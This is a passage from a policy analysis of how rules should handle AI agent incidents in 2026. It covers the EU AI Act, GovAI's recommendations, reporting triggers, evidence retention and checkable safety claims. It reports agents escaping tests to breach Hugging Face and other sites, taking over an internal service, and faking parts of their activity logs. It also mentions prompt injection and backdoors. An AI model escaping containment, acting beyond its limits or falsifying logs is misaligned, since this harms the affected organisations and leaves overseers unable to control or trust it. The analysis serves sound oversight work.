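None of this helps with the incidents of 2026, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 73 depends on the high-risk category, so in practice it starts on those dates too.

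### What the AI Office learns before release

The Code also requires signatories to send the AI Office something close to a capability report, called a Safety and Security Model Report, before releasing a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it covers the risks the developer identified, how it analysed and reduced them, how the model behaves, what outside evaluators found, and any material changes. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards. This access should produce the safeguards-off results that a regulator needs.

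Like California's transparency report, it describes a model and can't cover the choices that operators make later. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring a new risk assessment when the way a model is built into products changes substantially. But if a hospital group let its purchasing agent start paying invoices, that would change one product, and the model's developer might never hear about it.

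The model report is also tied to release, so OpenAI may never have had to produce one for its research model. Some of the Code's duties do apply earlier. Developers must settle their safety framework at least two weeks before launch, test models at set points during development, and continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable.

### Two readings of the testing exemption

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains.

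Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, think the exemption applies as written. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes them as saying that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". They want new law and object that the EU shelved rules on liability for harm caused by AI. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel is more tentative. He told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that there was no clear consensus on models still in testing. He attributed this to the Act being product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market".

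The Commission has described its position in at least three ways. It told Soares that developers' duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which would include all testing. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a developer lost control of a model and this affected the EU's internal market. According to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, an unnamed official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

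The official's version has the least support in the text. The exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but none for tests that go wrong. The Commission could argue that the ExploitGym run became a real-world test when the agents reached live servers. However, the Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data. That describes a planned trial, such as letting an agent handle real invoices for a month, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face.

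A better argument for the Commission is that the exemption covers only testing. Breaking into another company's servers is not a test in any ordinary sense, even if it starts during one. Article 55 also requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. A duty to consider the risks of development would be fairly weak if it began only after development ended. A developer could reply that Article 55 applies only to models already on the market, and that "development" refers to faults in those models that began in training.

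Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a related theory from unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission would then not have to establish exactly when a test stopped counting as one. It could instead ask whether OpenAI had taken the risk of an escape seriously, and the alert on 27 June would be useful evidence.

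Whether a model was already on the market could matter as much as the escape. The exemption covers work on a model before its release. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* describes only the more advanced of the two models in the Hugging Face case as still in a pre-launch phase. If OpenAI was already selling the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the EU, the exemption's plain wording no longer covered its tests of Sol. The Commission would then have a simpler case, but a smaller one because Sol only repeated parts of the activity.

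The Commission's conclusion is defensible but risky to rely on. Article 55 gives reasonable support to the claim that duties cover a model's whole life, and that claim fits the Code. There is much less support for the claim that the Act starts to apply when an agent escapes. That would also be a poor rule, because a developer would have no enforceable duty to contain its agents properly until containment had failed.

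Even if the Act applies, some of its remedies don't suit an unreleased model. The Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, but OpenAI never offered the research model to anyone. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned Soares that a company could also respond by shutting down one model and using another. He suggested that regulators specify what they could require, such as cutting off internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. Such an order would be far more useful than a recall during training and testing.

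### Does a breach without injury count?

The definition of a serious incident is a separate problem that would remain even if Parliament deleted the testing exemption. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to one of the four kinds of harm. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, and there is no sign that it irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Calling the loss of private code and credentials "serious harm to property" would stretch the meaning of the phrase.

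Some incidents are more likely to qualify under the category of fundamental rights. The EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so an agent that exposed personal data might cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. This probably doesn't apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, where the agents are known to have accessed very little customer content. It might apply to other intrusions, since California alleges that some involved employees' personal data.

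Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance isn't binding. They think the Act's definition arguably excludes the Hugging Face attack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the definition covers the attack, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

The argument matters less for OpenAI because it signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. It would be awkward for the company to claim afterwards that such a breach was not a serious incident. A developer that hadn't signed could make that claim more easily. A court would also start from the Act, which lists four harms, and neither guidance nor a voluntary code can add a fifth.

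The DseWiki case fits the rules less easily. Posting on an open wiki may not be a security breach, and the harm was mostly a moderator's wasted time. The site is German, however, so the Commission's test of an effect on the EU market might be easier to meet for the wiki than for Hugging Face, an American company, while the test of serious harm would be harder to meet. Under the Code, near misses can prompt a developer to review its safety framework, but they have no reporting deadline of their own.

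### What the Commission has opened

OpenAI and Anthropic both quickly told the Commission about their best-known incidents. On 31 July, officials said both companies had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public a day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so its notice came well within the Code's five-day limit. The officials expected both companies to send more information.

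The reporting record is worse for cases that looked less like hacking. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, and suggests that the company may be interpreting the duty to report narrowly. Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on how serious the incident was, and the Commission hasn't published a finding on that.

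It is also unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* and other outlets understood the Commission to have confirmed such a report on 7 September, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the case. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026) quotes Regnier as confirming "an incident report" from OpenAI while answering questions about the wiki, without saying what the report was about. The accounts may conflict because he meant the notice about Hugging Face.

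The Commission could not investigate or fine developers under these rules until 2 August 2026, after most of the known incidents had happened. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq, it sent one set to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent a larger set, unrelated to agents escaping tests, to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

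In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. According to Hardwareluxx, it considered the information the companies had volunteered insufficient. Bloomberg reports that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. The second question suggests that the Commission did not yet have all the facts it needed for its legal theory. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had also called a 9 October meeting of the AI Office's scientific advisory panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio.

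The October requests for information were a preliminary step that comes before formal proceedings. Several outlets called them an investigation, which is fair in everyday language, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January, but the Commission's spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. At that point, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings over the incidents, found no breach of the Act and imposed no fine.

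According to Mondaq, a company that ignores one of the requests or answers inaccurately can still be fined up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover. A company that misled the Commission now could therefore be fined even if a court later decided the original test was exempt. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself and require corrective measures. Companies that build products on a model can also file complaints against its developer, but an affected party such as the wiki's moderator can't.

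The AI Office may not be able to use these powers quickly. It has around 125 staff, and Benifei and Pandit told AFP that it needs more technical experts. The Office took months to get access to test Anthropic's Mythos model, following US export control orders, and an EU official admitted this could happen again. Formal proceedings against two American companies would also annoy President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms.

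### Australia's Medicare case

Australia had no equivalent of Article 55 when an OpenAI agent breached its Medicare statistics portal. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. If the 84-day delay that California alleges ended with that email, OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover the breach.

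OpenAI later apologised for its handling of the case and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. The European rules address this mistake by allowing a short first report and naming an office to receive it. If the breach was serious enough to count, the Code would have cut the month to five days, though it would not have shortened the eight weeks before. But OpenAI would have owed that report to the AI Office in Brussels. Neither Article 55 nor the Code's deadlines would have required it to tell the Australian government, and its apology created no deadline that Australia could enforce in future.

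## How should a rule for reporting agent failures be designed?

A named office and a short first report would have helped in the Australian case, but a reporting rule must also specify what triggers a report, when the reporting period starts, who reports, what evidence they must keep, who reads the report and what protection the reporter gets.

### Control incidents and near misses

The best starting point for a reporting trigger is a pair of definitions that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. They define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. Events in development, testing or ordinary use all count, even if they affect nobody outside. A near miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent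 risk of a control incident but did not become one.

This definition covers far more than California's four categories or the EU's four kinds of harm. The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the agent is the source and doesn't have to break into anything, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. Their examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outsiders, so the definition would probably cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

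"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. If the employer in the Lisbon example tells its travel agent to ignore the 900-euro budget, buying an expensive ticket is not a control incident, but it may be one if the agent ignores the budget on its own. The agencies also treat an action as instructed when it results from a prompt injection, such as hidden text on a hotel's website that tells visiting agents to forward their users' passport numbers, so they don't count it as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat a model with a deliberately planted fault, or backdoor, the same way.

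It makes sense to separate the two because their causes and remedies differ. As Hoefer puts it, in one case someone is trying to make the system misbehave, and in the other nobody told it to. An operator facing an attacker will want to filter what the agent reads. If an agent ignores a budget unprompted, it may need different training, or the bank may need to refuse the payment.

The exclusion works badly as a reporting trigger, though, because the operator often won't know the cause when the report is due. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The flaw let a malicious email extract confidential data. Even after Microsoft had fixed it, outsiders could not tell whether the assistant had mistaken the attacker's instructions for its user's or had recognised them as the attacker's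 and complied anyway. Answering that question requires the activity logs, which a reporting rule is supposed to secure.

Some cases also fall between the two categories. On OpenAI's message board, agents acted on tips from other agents, which were neither their operators nor obviously adversaries. An agent might also follow an attacker's instruction for one step, then do several harmful things the attacker never asked for.

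A TechRadar contributor from the security firm Mitiga objects that the exclusion leaves a blind spot for companies that deploy agents. He sells security services to such companies, but his point is sound, because the airline or hotel needs the same warning whoever was responsible. A better rule would require a report whenever an agent breaches its operator's limits. The form would ask whether an attacker was involved and accept "not yet known" as an answer.

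### GovAI's seven recommendations

A month before the agencies published their definitions, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, proposed changes to the existing reporting laws. Its brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, victims, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements, although several jurisdictions already required reporting.

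| Recommendation | A failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Extend compulsory reporting to near misses | OpenAI let a test run continue after an alert on 27 June, and no outsider heard of the alert |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Most of the 2026 incidents happened there, and lawyers dispute whether EU law applies |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Outside reviews of the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited in scope |
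| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face could not identify the intruder for about a week |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Operators discovered some incidents months later, when other parties' logs may have gone |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | A full account of a failure can help a plaintiff or prosecutor |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that they happen and share the lessons | OpenAI repaired its systems on 5 and 6 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July |

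GovAI itself points to California's threshold, under which the Hugging Face breach required no report, and to the lack of any EU requirement to investigate incidents independently or share lessons across the industry. The other pairings in the table apply GovAI's recommendations to the events of 2026.

### Near misses without a flood of reports

AI incident reporting systems and definitions differ on whether they include near misses, which are events that nearly caused harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes them, while the definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, does not. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms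 from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine such industries, counts near misses as incidents.

A wider trigger might have alerted a regulator before the Hugging Face breach. On 5 July, staff found that the agents had taken over an internal OpenAI service. The takeover had harmed no one outside the company, but it already met the October definition of a control incident. If such incidents had to be reported within 72 hours, a regulator would have heard by 8 July, a day before the first recorded action against Hugging Face, and could have asked why tests had resumed on 7 July. The regulator might still have failed to read the report in time or to understand it.

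The main objection is that a regulator would receive more reports than it could handle. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the volume of automated alerts already burdens the people who check them.

American car regulators faced a similar problem. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A crash qualified if the system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so companies didn't have to decide whether the system was to blame before reporting. They had to report the most serious crashes within one day, which NHTSA later extended to five days. Companies running self-driving vehicles could put minor crashes in a monthly report.

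The number of reports was manageable. NHTSA's first summaries, published in June 2022 and covering about ten months, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving systems. Nobody was injured in 108 of the 130. But NHTSA warned against using the figures to rank companies. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, partly because its cars send crash data back to the company automatically. Similarly, AI developers that search their logs thoroughly will report more failures and look worse in such rankings.

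A rule for agents could use similar tiers. A control incident would need its own report, filed promptly, if it reached an outside party or involved tampering with monitoring. Less serious incidents and near misses could go into a quarterly summary, grouped by cause, with the total number of runs so that a regulator can calculate their rate.

The rule must also say how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask when one incident ends and whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs in AISI's July test. These could count as one incident, 10 or 19. I would count them as one for the purpose of notice and include the other numbers in the report.

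### When the clock starts

A regulator needs to know when an incident occurred, when the operator discovered it and when the operator reported it. According to TechRadar, Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false police tip, and a reporting deadline counted from discovery would not include any of those days.

A sensible compromise is to count the reporting deadline from when anyone working for the operator has reasonable grounds to think that an agent has acted outside its limits, whether or not they know why. Counting from the event itself would be unfair, because nobody can report what they don't know about. Counting from when the company confirms the cause would be worse, because a slow investigation would postpone the deadline. Every report should also give the dates of the event, the first reasonable grounds for suspicion and the confirmation of the cause, so that a regulator can see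 which companies keep discovering incidents months late and ask about their monitoring.

In its 2026 slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, advises governments to avoid deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. A rule that requires a short first notice and lets the analysis follow would largely address this concern.

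### A worked example: the café licences

In this invented example, a company is testing an agent that applies for licences to put café tables on the pavement. The agent is supposed to use a practice copy of a city's licensing website. On 3 March the practice site is offline, and the agent files 14 applications on the real one. An engineer notices the city's receipt numbers in the test records on 21 April, and the company notifies the regulator and the city the next day.

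Anthropic's visa applications came about in a similar way. According to Hoefer, the model filed them on the live website in May and August after a practice form failed to load, and the State Department processed none of them.

| | First notice, 22 April | Update, 5 May | Final report, 20 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Filed at least 14 applications on 3 March | Filed 17, including three on 10 March | No further filings found |
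| Who was affected | The city | Also a real café whose name the agent used | Also two genuine applicants, each delayed by a week |
| Current state | Company has halted the test | Test still halted; city has withdrawn the applications | Test still halted until the regulator has read the report |
| Attacker involved? | Not yet known | No sign of one | None found |
| Cause | Not yet known | Practice site was offline on both dates | Live site was reachable, instructions did not mention it, and the scoring program accepted any receipt number |
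| Evidence kept | Test records and model version | Also the city's server logs | Also a reconstruction of both days |
| Next step | Update within 14 days of discovery | Final report within 60 days of discovery | Regulator checks the repairs in six months |

The company did very well when measured from discovery, because it gave notice within a day. But the agent's applications had been in the city's system for 49 days before anyone at the company noticed them. The final report should explain that delay as well as the filings.

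The early notice gave the city time to withdraw the false applications before an inspector wasted a morning on them, and to save its server logs. If the city normally deleted logs after 90 days, it would have lost the entries for 3 March on 1 June, almost three weeks before the final report.

The first notice was wrong about the number of applications and incomplete about who was affected. Neither should bring a penalty, because the company reported what it knew and corrected the notice. Companies that expect punishment for honest mistakes will wait to report until they are certain.

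### Who reports

The café company built the agent and ran the test, so it was the obvious one to file a report. When several companies are involved, the main duty should fall on the operator, which knows what task it set and what permissions it gave. The developer should have to supply the model's records and report anything it discovers itself. An outside evaluator should report incidents in its own tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* notes that AISI's monitoring detected the July problem and its team contained it within an hour, so in that case the evaluator was the first to know.

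A rule limited to large developers would miss many failures. Matias and Zhang argue that thresholds based on the computing power used in training cannot account for agents, and that a rule should instead be based on an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works. They cite University of Toronto researchers, who showed in June that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Because developers of open models have so few records, Matias and Zhang want reporting along the whole supply chain.

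Matias and Zhang are right about the gap, but a duty on every operator could be far too heavy. Someone whose agent books a restaurant table for the wrong evening shouldn't have to report it to the government. The threshold could depend on what the agent can do. A business would then report control incidents involving payments, other people's personal data or access to outside systems, whichever model it used. Matias and Zhang also suggest shared infrastructure to make reporting cheaper, and a small firm could reasonably expect a short online form.

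None of this will reach an anonymous person who runs an open model with bad intentions. In such cases, and when an honest operator notices nothing, the affected party has to report the failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study was not specifically about agents, but it is a good reason to accept reports from anyone. NIST, NSA and CISA also ask operators to set up channels for outsiders' reports, but an affected party can use these only if it knows whose agent it was, which the moderator of DseWiki did not know.

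In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) drew on other industries to argue for a mixed system before agents were common. For agents, the natural mixture would be compulsory reports from operators and voluntary reports from everyone else, since each group sees things the other misses.

### What evidence an investigator needs

An investigator may need to reconstruct the events that a report summarises. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training and the software around the model. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Ezell and colleagues use this last term only to sort behaviour and don't assume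 that an agent thinks like a person.

In the café example, the scoring program was a system factor if training had taught the model to obtain receipt numbers by any means. The offline practice site was a contextual factor. The cognitive error is harder to identify. If the agent never detected that it was on the real site, clearer labelling might fix the problem. If it detected this and filed anyway, the company has a more serious problem and should look for the same behaviour in other tasks.

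To tell these apart, Ezell and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence:

- activity logs, including the instructions, the material the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions;
- documentation of the system, with the exact version and a record of recent changes;
- information about the tools, including what each one allowed, what state it was in and any errors it returned.

By default, a report would include the agent's exact version, basic facts about its tools and a redacted log. The company would keep the complete logs and more sensitive documents, and give them to an investigator on request. In serious cases, it might also have to give the investigator access to the model itself. This division would keep most personal data and trade secrets out of the regulator's files.

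An agent's written reasoning can reveal a plan or a false assumption, but it is an imperfect record, and agents in the Hugging Face case faked parts of their activity logs. An investigator should therefore compare the operator's records with those of the system the agent reached, which in the café example are the city's server logs.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621, November 2026) covers a workshop held in May, before most of the incidents became public. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. They recommended common report formats, better preservation of evidence and detailed records of models, data sources, agents and identities. These are practitioners' views, not measurements, but the summer's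 events gave them a good deal of support.

Because a rerun may produce a different result, the operator has to save the original conditions. According to the National Law Review, the October guidance says operators should preserve the model's weights, the test environment and the network logs as far as an investigation requires, along with records of actions that a safeguard blocked. They should also keep time-stamped logs that nobody can alter undetected, and have people verify the key facts. If they use AI to help check the evidence, they should include models from outside the family under investigation.

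It is harder to decide how long to keep the evidence. TechRadar's contributor compares a typical log retention period of 90 days with the 72 days that Anthropic took to detect the police tip, the 84 days before Australia heard from OpenAI and the roughly four months Google took to confirm a breach of three companies. In the first two cases, an affected party had at most a few weeks left to save its logs. In the third, the logs might already have been deleted. In 2025, when Ezell and colleagues were writing, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its policies, so the longer period would be little help with an incident that nobody had detected.

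Keeping everything for years is also risky, because the logs may contain medical details, passwords or private messages. MeriTalk reports that participants in the NIST workshop recognised this tension but did not resolve it. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as for agents that handle money. Based on the 2026 record, a year would be a sensible minimum for agents that can change outside systems, while the period could be much shorter for agents that only read public web pages. An operator that suspects an incident should stop deleting anything relevant.

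### Who reads the report

The rule should require different reports for different readers. The affected party needs to know which systems the agent reached, when, and whether it still has access. The regulator needs a fuller account of the incident. Other developers need to know about weaknesses that their own agents or test environments might share, and the public needs enough information to judge whether companies and regulators are doing their jobs.

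The October guidance asks operators to serve all of these readers. The National Law Review reports that operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent used those systems only to reach something else. In the Hugging Face case, that would include the company whose customer's account the agents used. Operators should also share timelines and transcripts with the affected party's responders. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should first meet their legal duties to government, then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. They should also tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

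Notifying the affected party is the part of this voluntary guidance that most deserves to become compulsory, since neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires it. The affected party should not have to wait for notice until the regulator receives its report.

Reports can also expose vulnerabilities. If a company publishes exactly how its agent reached another company's servers, someone else may use the same route before the second company has closed it. The company should therefore disclose in stages, giving the technical details to the affected party at once and to the regulator in confidence, but leaving them out of the public version until the repair is complete. To prevent companies from citing security to stay silent indefinitely, the rule could set a date by which they must publish a summary unless the regulator agrees to a delay.

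The Frontier Model Forum, which runs a channel for developers to warn one another about threats and weaknesses, advises governments not to design information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. A rule could address this by providing that a message to another developer doesn't itself start the reporting deadline running. The incident being discussed should still start it, because otherwise companies could discuss a failure among themselves for months without the affected party knowing.

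### Protection for candid reporters

A candid report can help a company's opponents in court, so the National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate, because legal privilege may then protect the findings. It notes that the October guidance does not address the subject. The advice is ordinary, but it could leave a regulator with a thin report and no way to see the analysis behind it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies or people who report promptly and honestly, to overcome developers' reluctance to disclose.

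American aviation has used such a bargain since the 1970s. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential accounts of near misses and their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA runs the system and removes the names before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, sees any report. A pilot who breaks a rule inadvertently and reports it within 10 days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot found to have broken the rules in the previous five years can't use it.

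Two features of aviation's reporting system would suit AI. NASA, which receives the reports, has no power to punish, and people must report by a deadline to be protected, which encourages them to report early. NIST might fill NASA's role for AI, since it is not an enforcement agency. But aviation's system mainly protects individuals, who may have little to gain from hiding a mistake once they are safe from punishment. An AI company would still have its reputation, its customers and perhaps a stock market listing to consider. Confidential reports from individual engineers might therefore be closer to the aviation model than reports from their employers.

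A safe harbour must not protect a company whose incident reports omit important facts its staff know, as Cruise's did after a robotaxi crash in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although its staff knew about it.

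Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report. The fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, but losing the permits took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads.

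Cruise had to report promptly and still left out the most important fact. California requires a "short and plain statement" of an AI incident, which would make a similar omission easy. The form should require the company to say what the agent did after it first exceeded its limits, whom it affected, and what the company knows but has not included. These questions would make it harder to file a report that is seriously misleading even though every statement in it is true.

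A safe harbour for agents could borrow from both industries. It would protect an operator from regulatory fines for an inadvertent incident if the operator reported on time, preserved the evidence and corrected mistakes as it found them. The operator would lose this protection if it knowingly left something out. The regulator would also need the power to impose a serious penalty for failing to report, because otherwise operators would have little reason to accept these terms. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests another incentive for voluntary schemes, a deposit that developers pay and gradually recover as they take part in good faith.

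GovAI recommends only a pilot, which seems right because nobody has tested such protection on AI companies. The pilot should not limit affected parties' claims for compensation. In the café example, the company could avoid a fine by reporting within a day and still owe the city for the staff time it spent withdrawing 17 applications.

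## When does a promise of responsible innovation become a claim that can be checked?

Under a reporting rule, a regulator learns about an agent's failure after it happens. Until then, regulators and the public mostly have developers' assurances that they build and test AI responsibly. An assurance can be checked once it specifies which agents it covers, what limits they will keep to and under what conditions, what evidence supports it, and what result would prove it wrong. The main commitments AI companies made in 2026 fall well short of this, although vague statements can sometimes be legally enforced too.

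"Responsible innovation" means something more demanding in research than in press releases. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, define it as caring for the future through "collective stewardship" of science and innovation. They say innovators should anticipate possible effects, question their own assumptions, involve the public, and change course based on what they learn. British research funders tried this approach on SPICE, a geoengineering project whose engineers wanted to fly a balloon holding up a kilometre-long hose. The funders required an independent panel to review the trial first, and the panel asked for more work on matters such as public opinion. The funders postponed the trial, which never took place.

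Companies and governments use such language more loosely. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes a nonbinding White House agreement to develop AI responsibly. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, who argue that a safer future depends on spreading the technology widely so that society can build defences, much as better roads and seat belts made driving safer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants "innovation that follows the law", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). None of these statements includes anything like the SPICE panel, which could raise objections before the trial began.

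### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, while Trump called it "morally binding". According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

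1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the company's teams and the outside auditor, and oversees repairs.

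The accord covers training, where many of the 2026 failures happened and where California's and the EU's rules are weakest. Parts of it are also easy to check. For example, the companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, so anyone can ask after that date whether they did.

It is much harder to check whether the controls work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, so two companies could pass very different tests and both claim success. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. The signatories still expect the arrangement to give the public confidence in the technology, and they accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

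### The parts of a checkable claim

The accord's most relevant promise for agents is that companies will ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Only the company knows what it intended, so it could decide afterwards that an intrusion was intended or that its controls had been adequate. The table shows how one of the companies might rewrite the promise, with invented details in the right-hand column.

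| Part of the claim | The accord | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents | The company's "models" | Every agent the company runs in training, testing or internal use, whether or not it has released the model |
| Which limits | No hacking or access in "unintended ways" | No agent sends anything to an outside computer that is missing from a list approved before the run |
| Under what conditions | During training and deployment | From 1 January to 30 June 2027, with product safeguards on or off; agents run by customers are excluded |
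| On what evidence | Internal controls, with internal and external checks | Network records for every run, kept for a year where the agents cannot alter them; an outside assessor checks 1,000 runs chosen at random |
| What would refute it | Not specified | One message to an unlisted computer, whoever finds it and whether or not it does harm; missing records for any run also count as a failure |

The posts on DseWiki in 2026 would have refuted this version of the claim, even though anyone may edit the wiki, because nobody had approved the site for those tests. But using the improvised message board would not have broken its limit, because the board was inside OpenAI's own systems. A regulator concerned about the board would need another claim covering communication between agents.

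A company might reasonably refuse to promise that something will never happen. It could promise a maximum rate instead, but showing that a rate is very low takes many runs. If each run has the same small chance p of breaking the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 100,000 fails, a company would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. Anthropic's review of its past runs covered fewer than half that number, so it would have been too small to support that claim even if it had found no problems.

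The calculation also assumes that runs are independent and that future tasks resemble past ones. Runs are not independent when agents share tips on a message board, because one discovery can make hundreds of runs fail together. A new model may also behave differently. A claimed rate should therefore apply to a named model and come with a limit on the damage a single failure could do.

A company can make specific claims but choose narrow ones that it is sure to meet. For example, its agents might never contact an unlisted computer but still misuse the listed ones. A regulator therefore needs an explanation of how the narrow claims together show that the system is safe.

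### Safety cases

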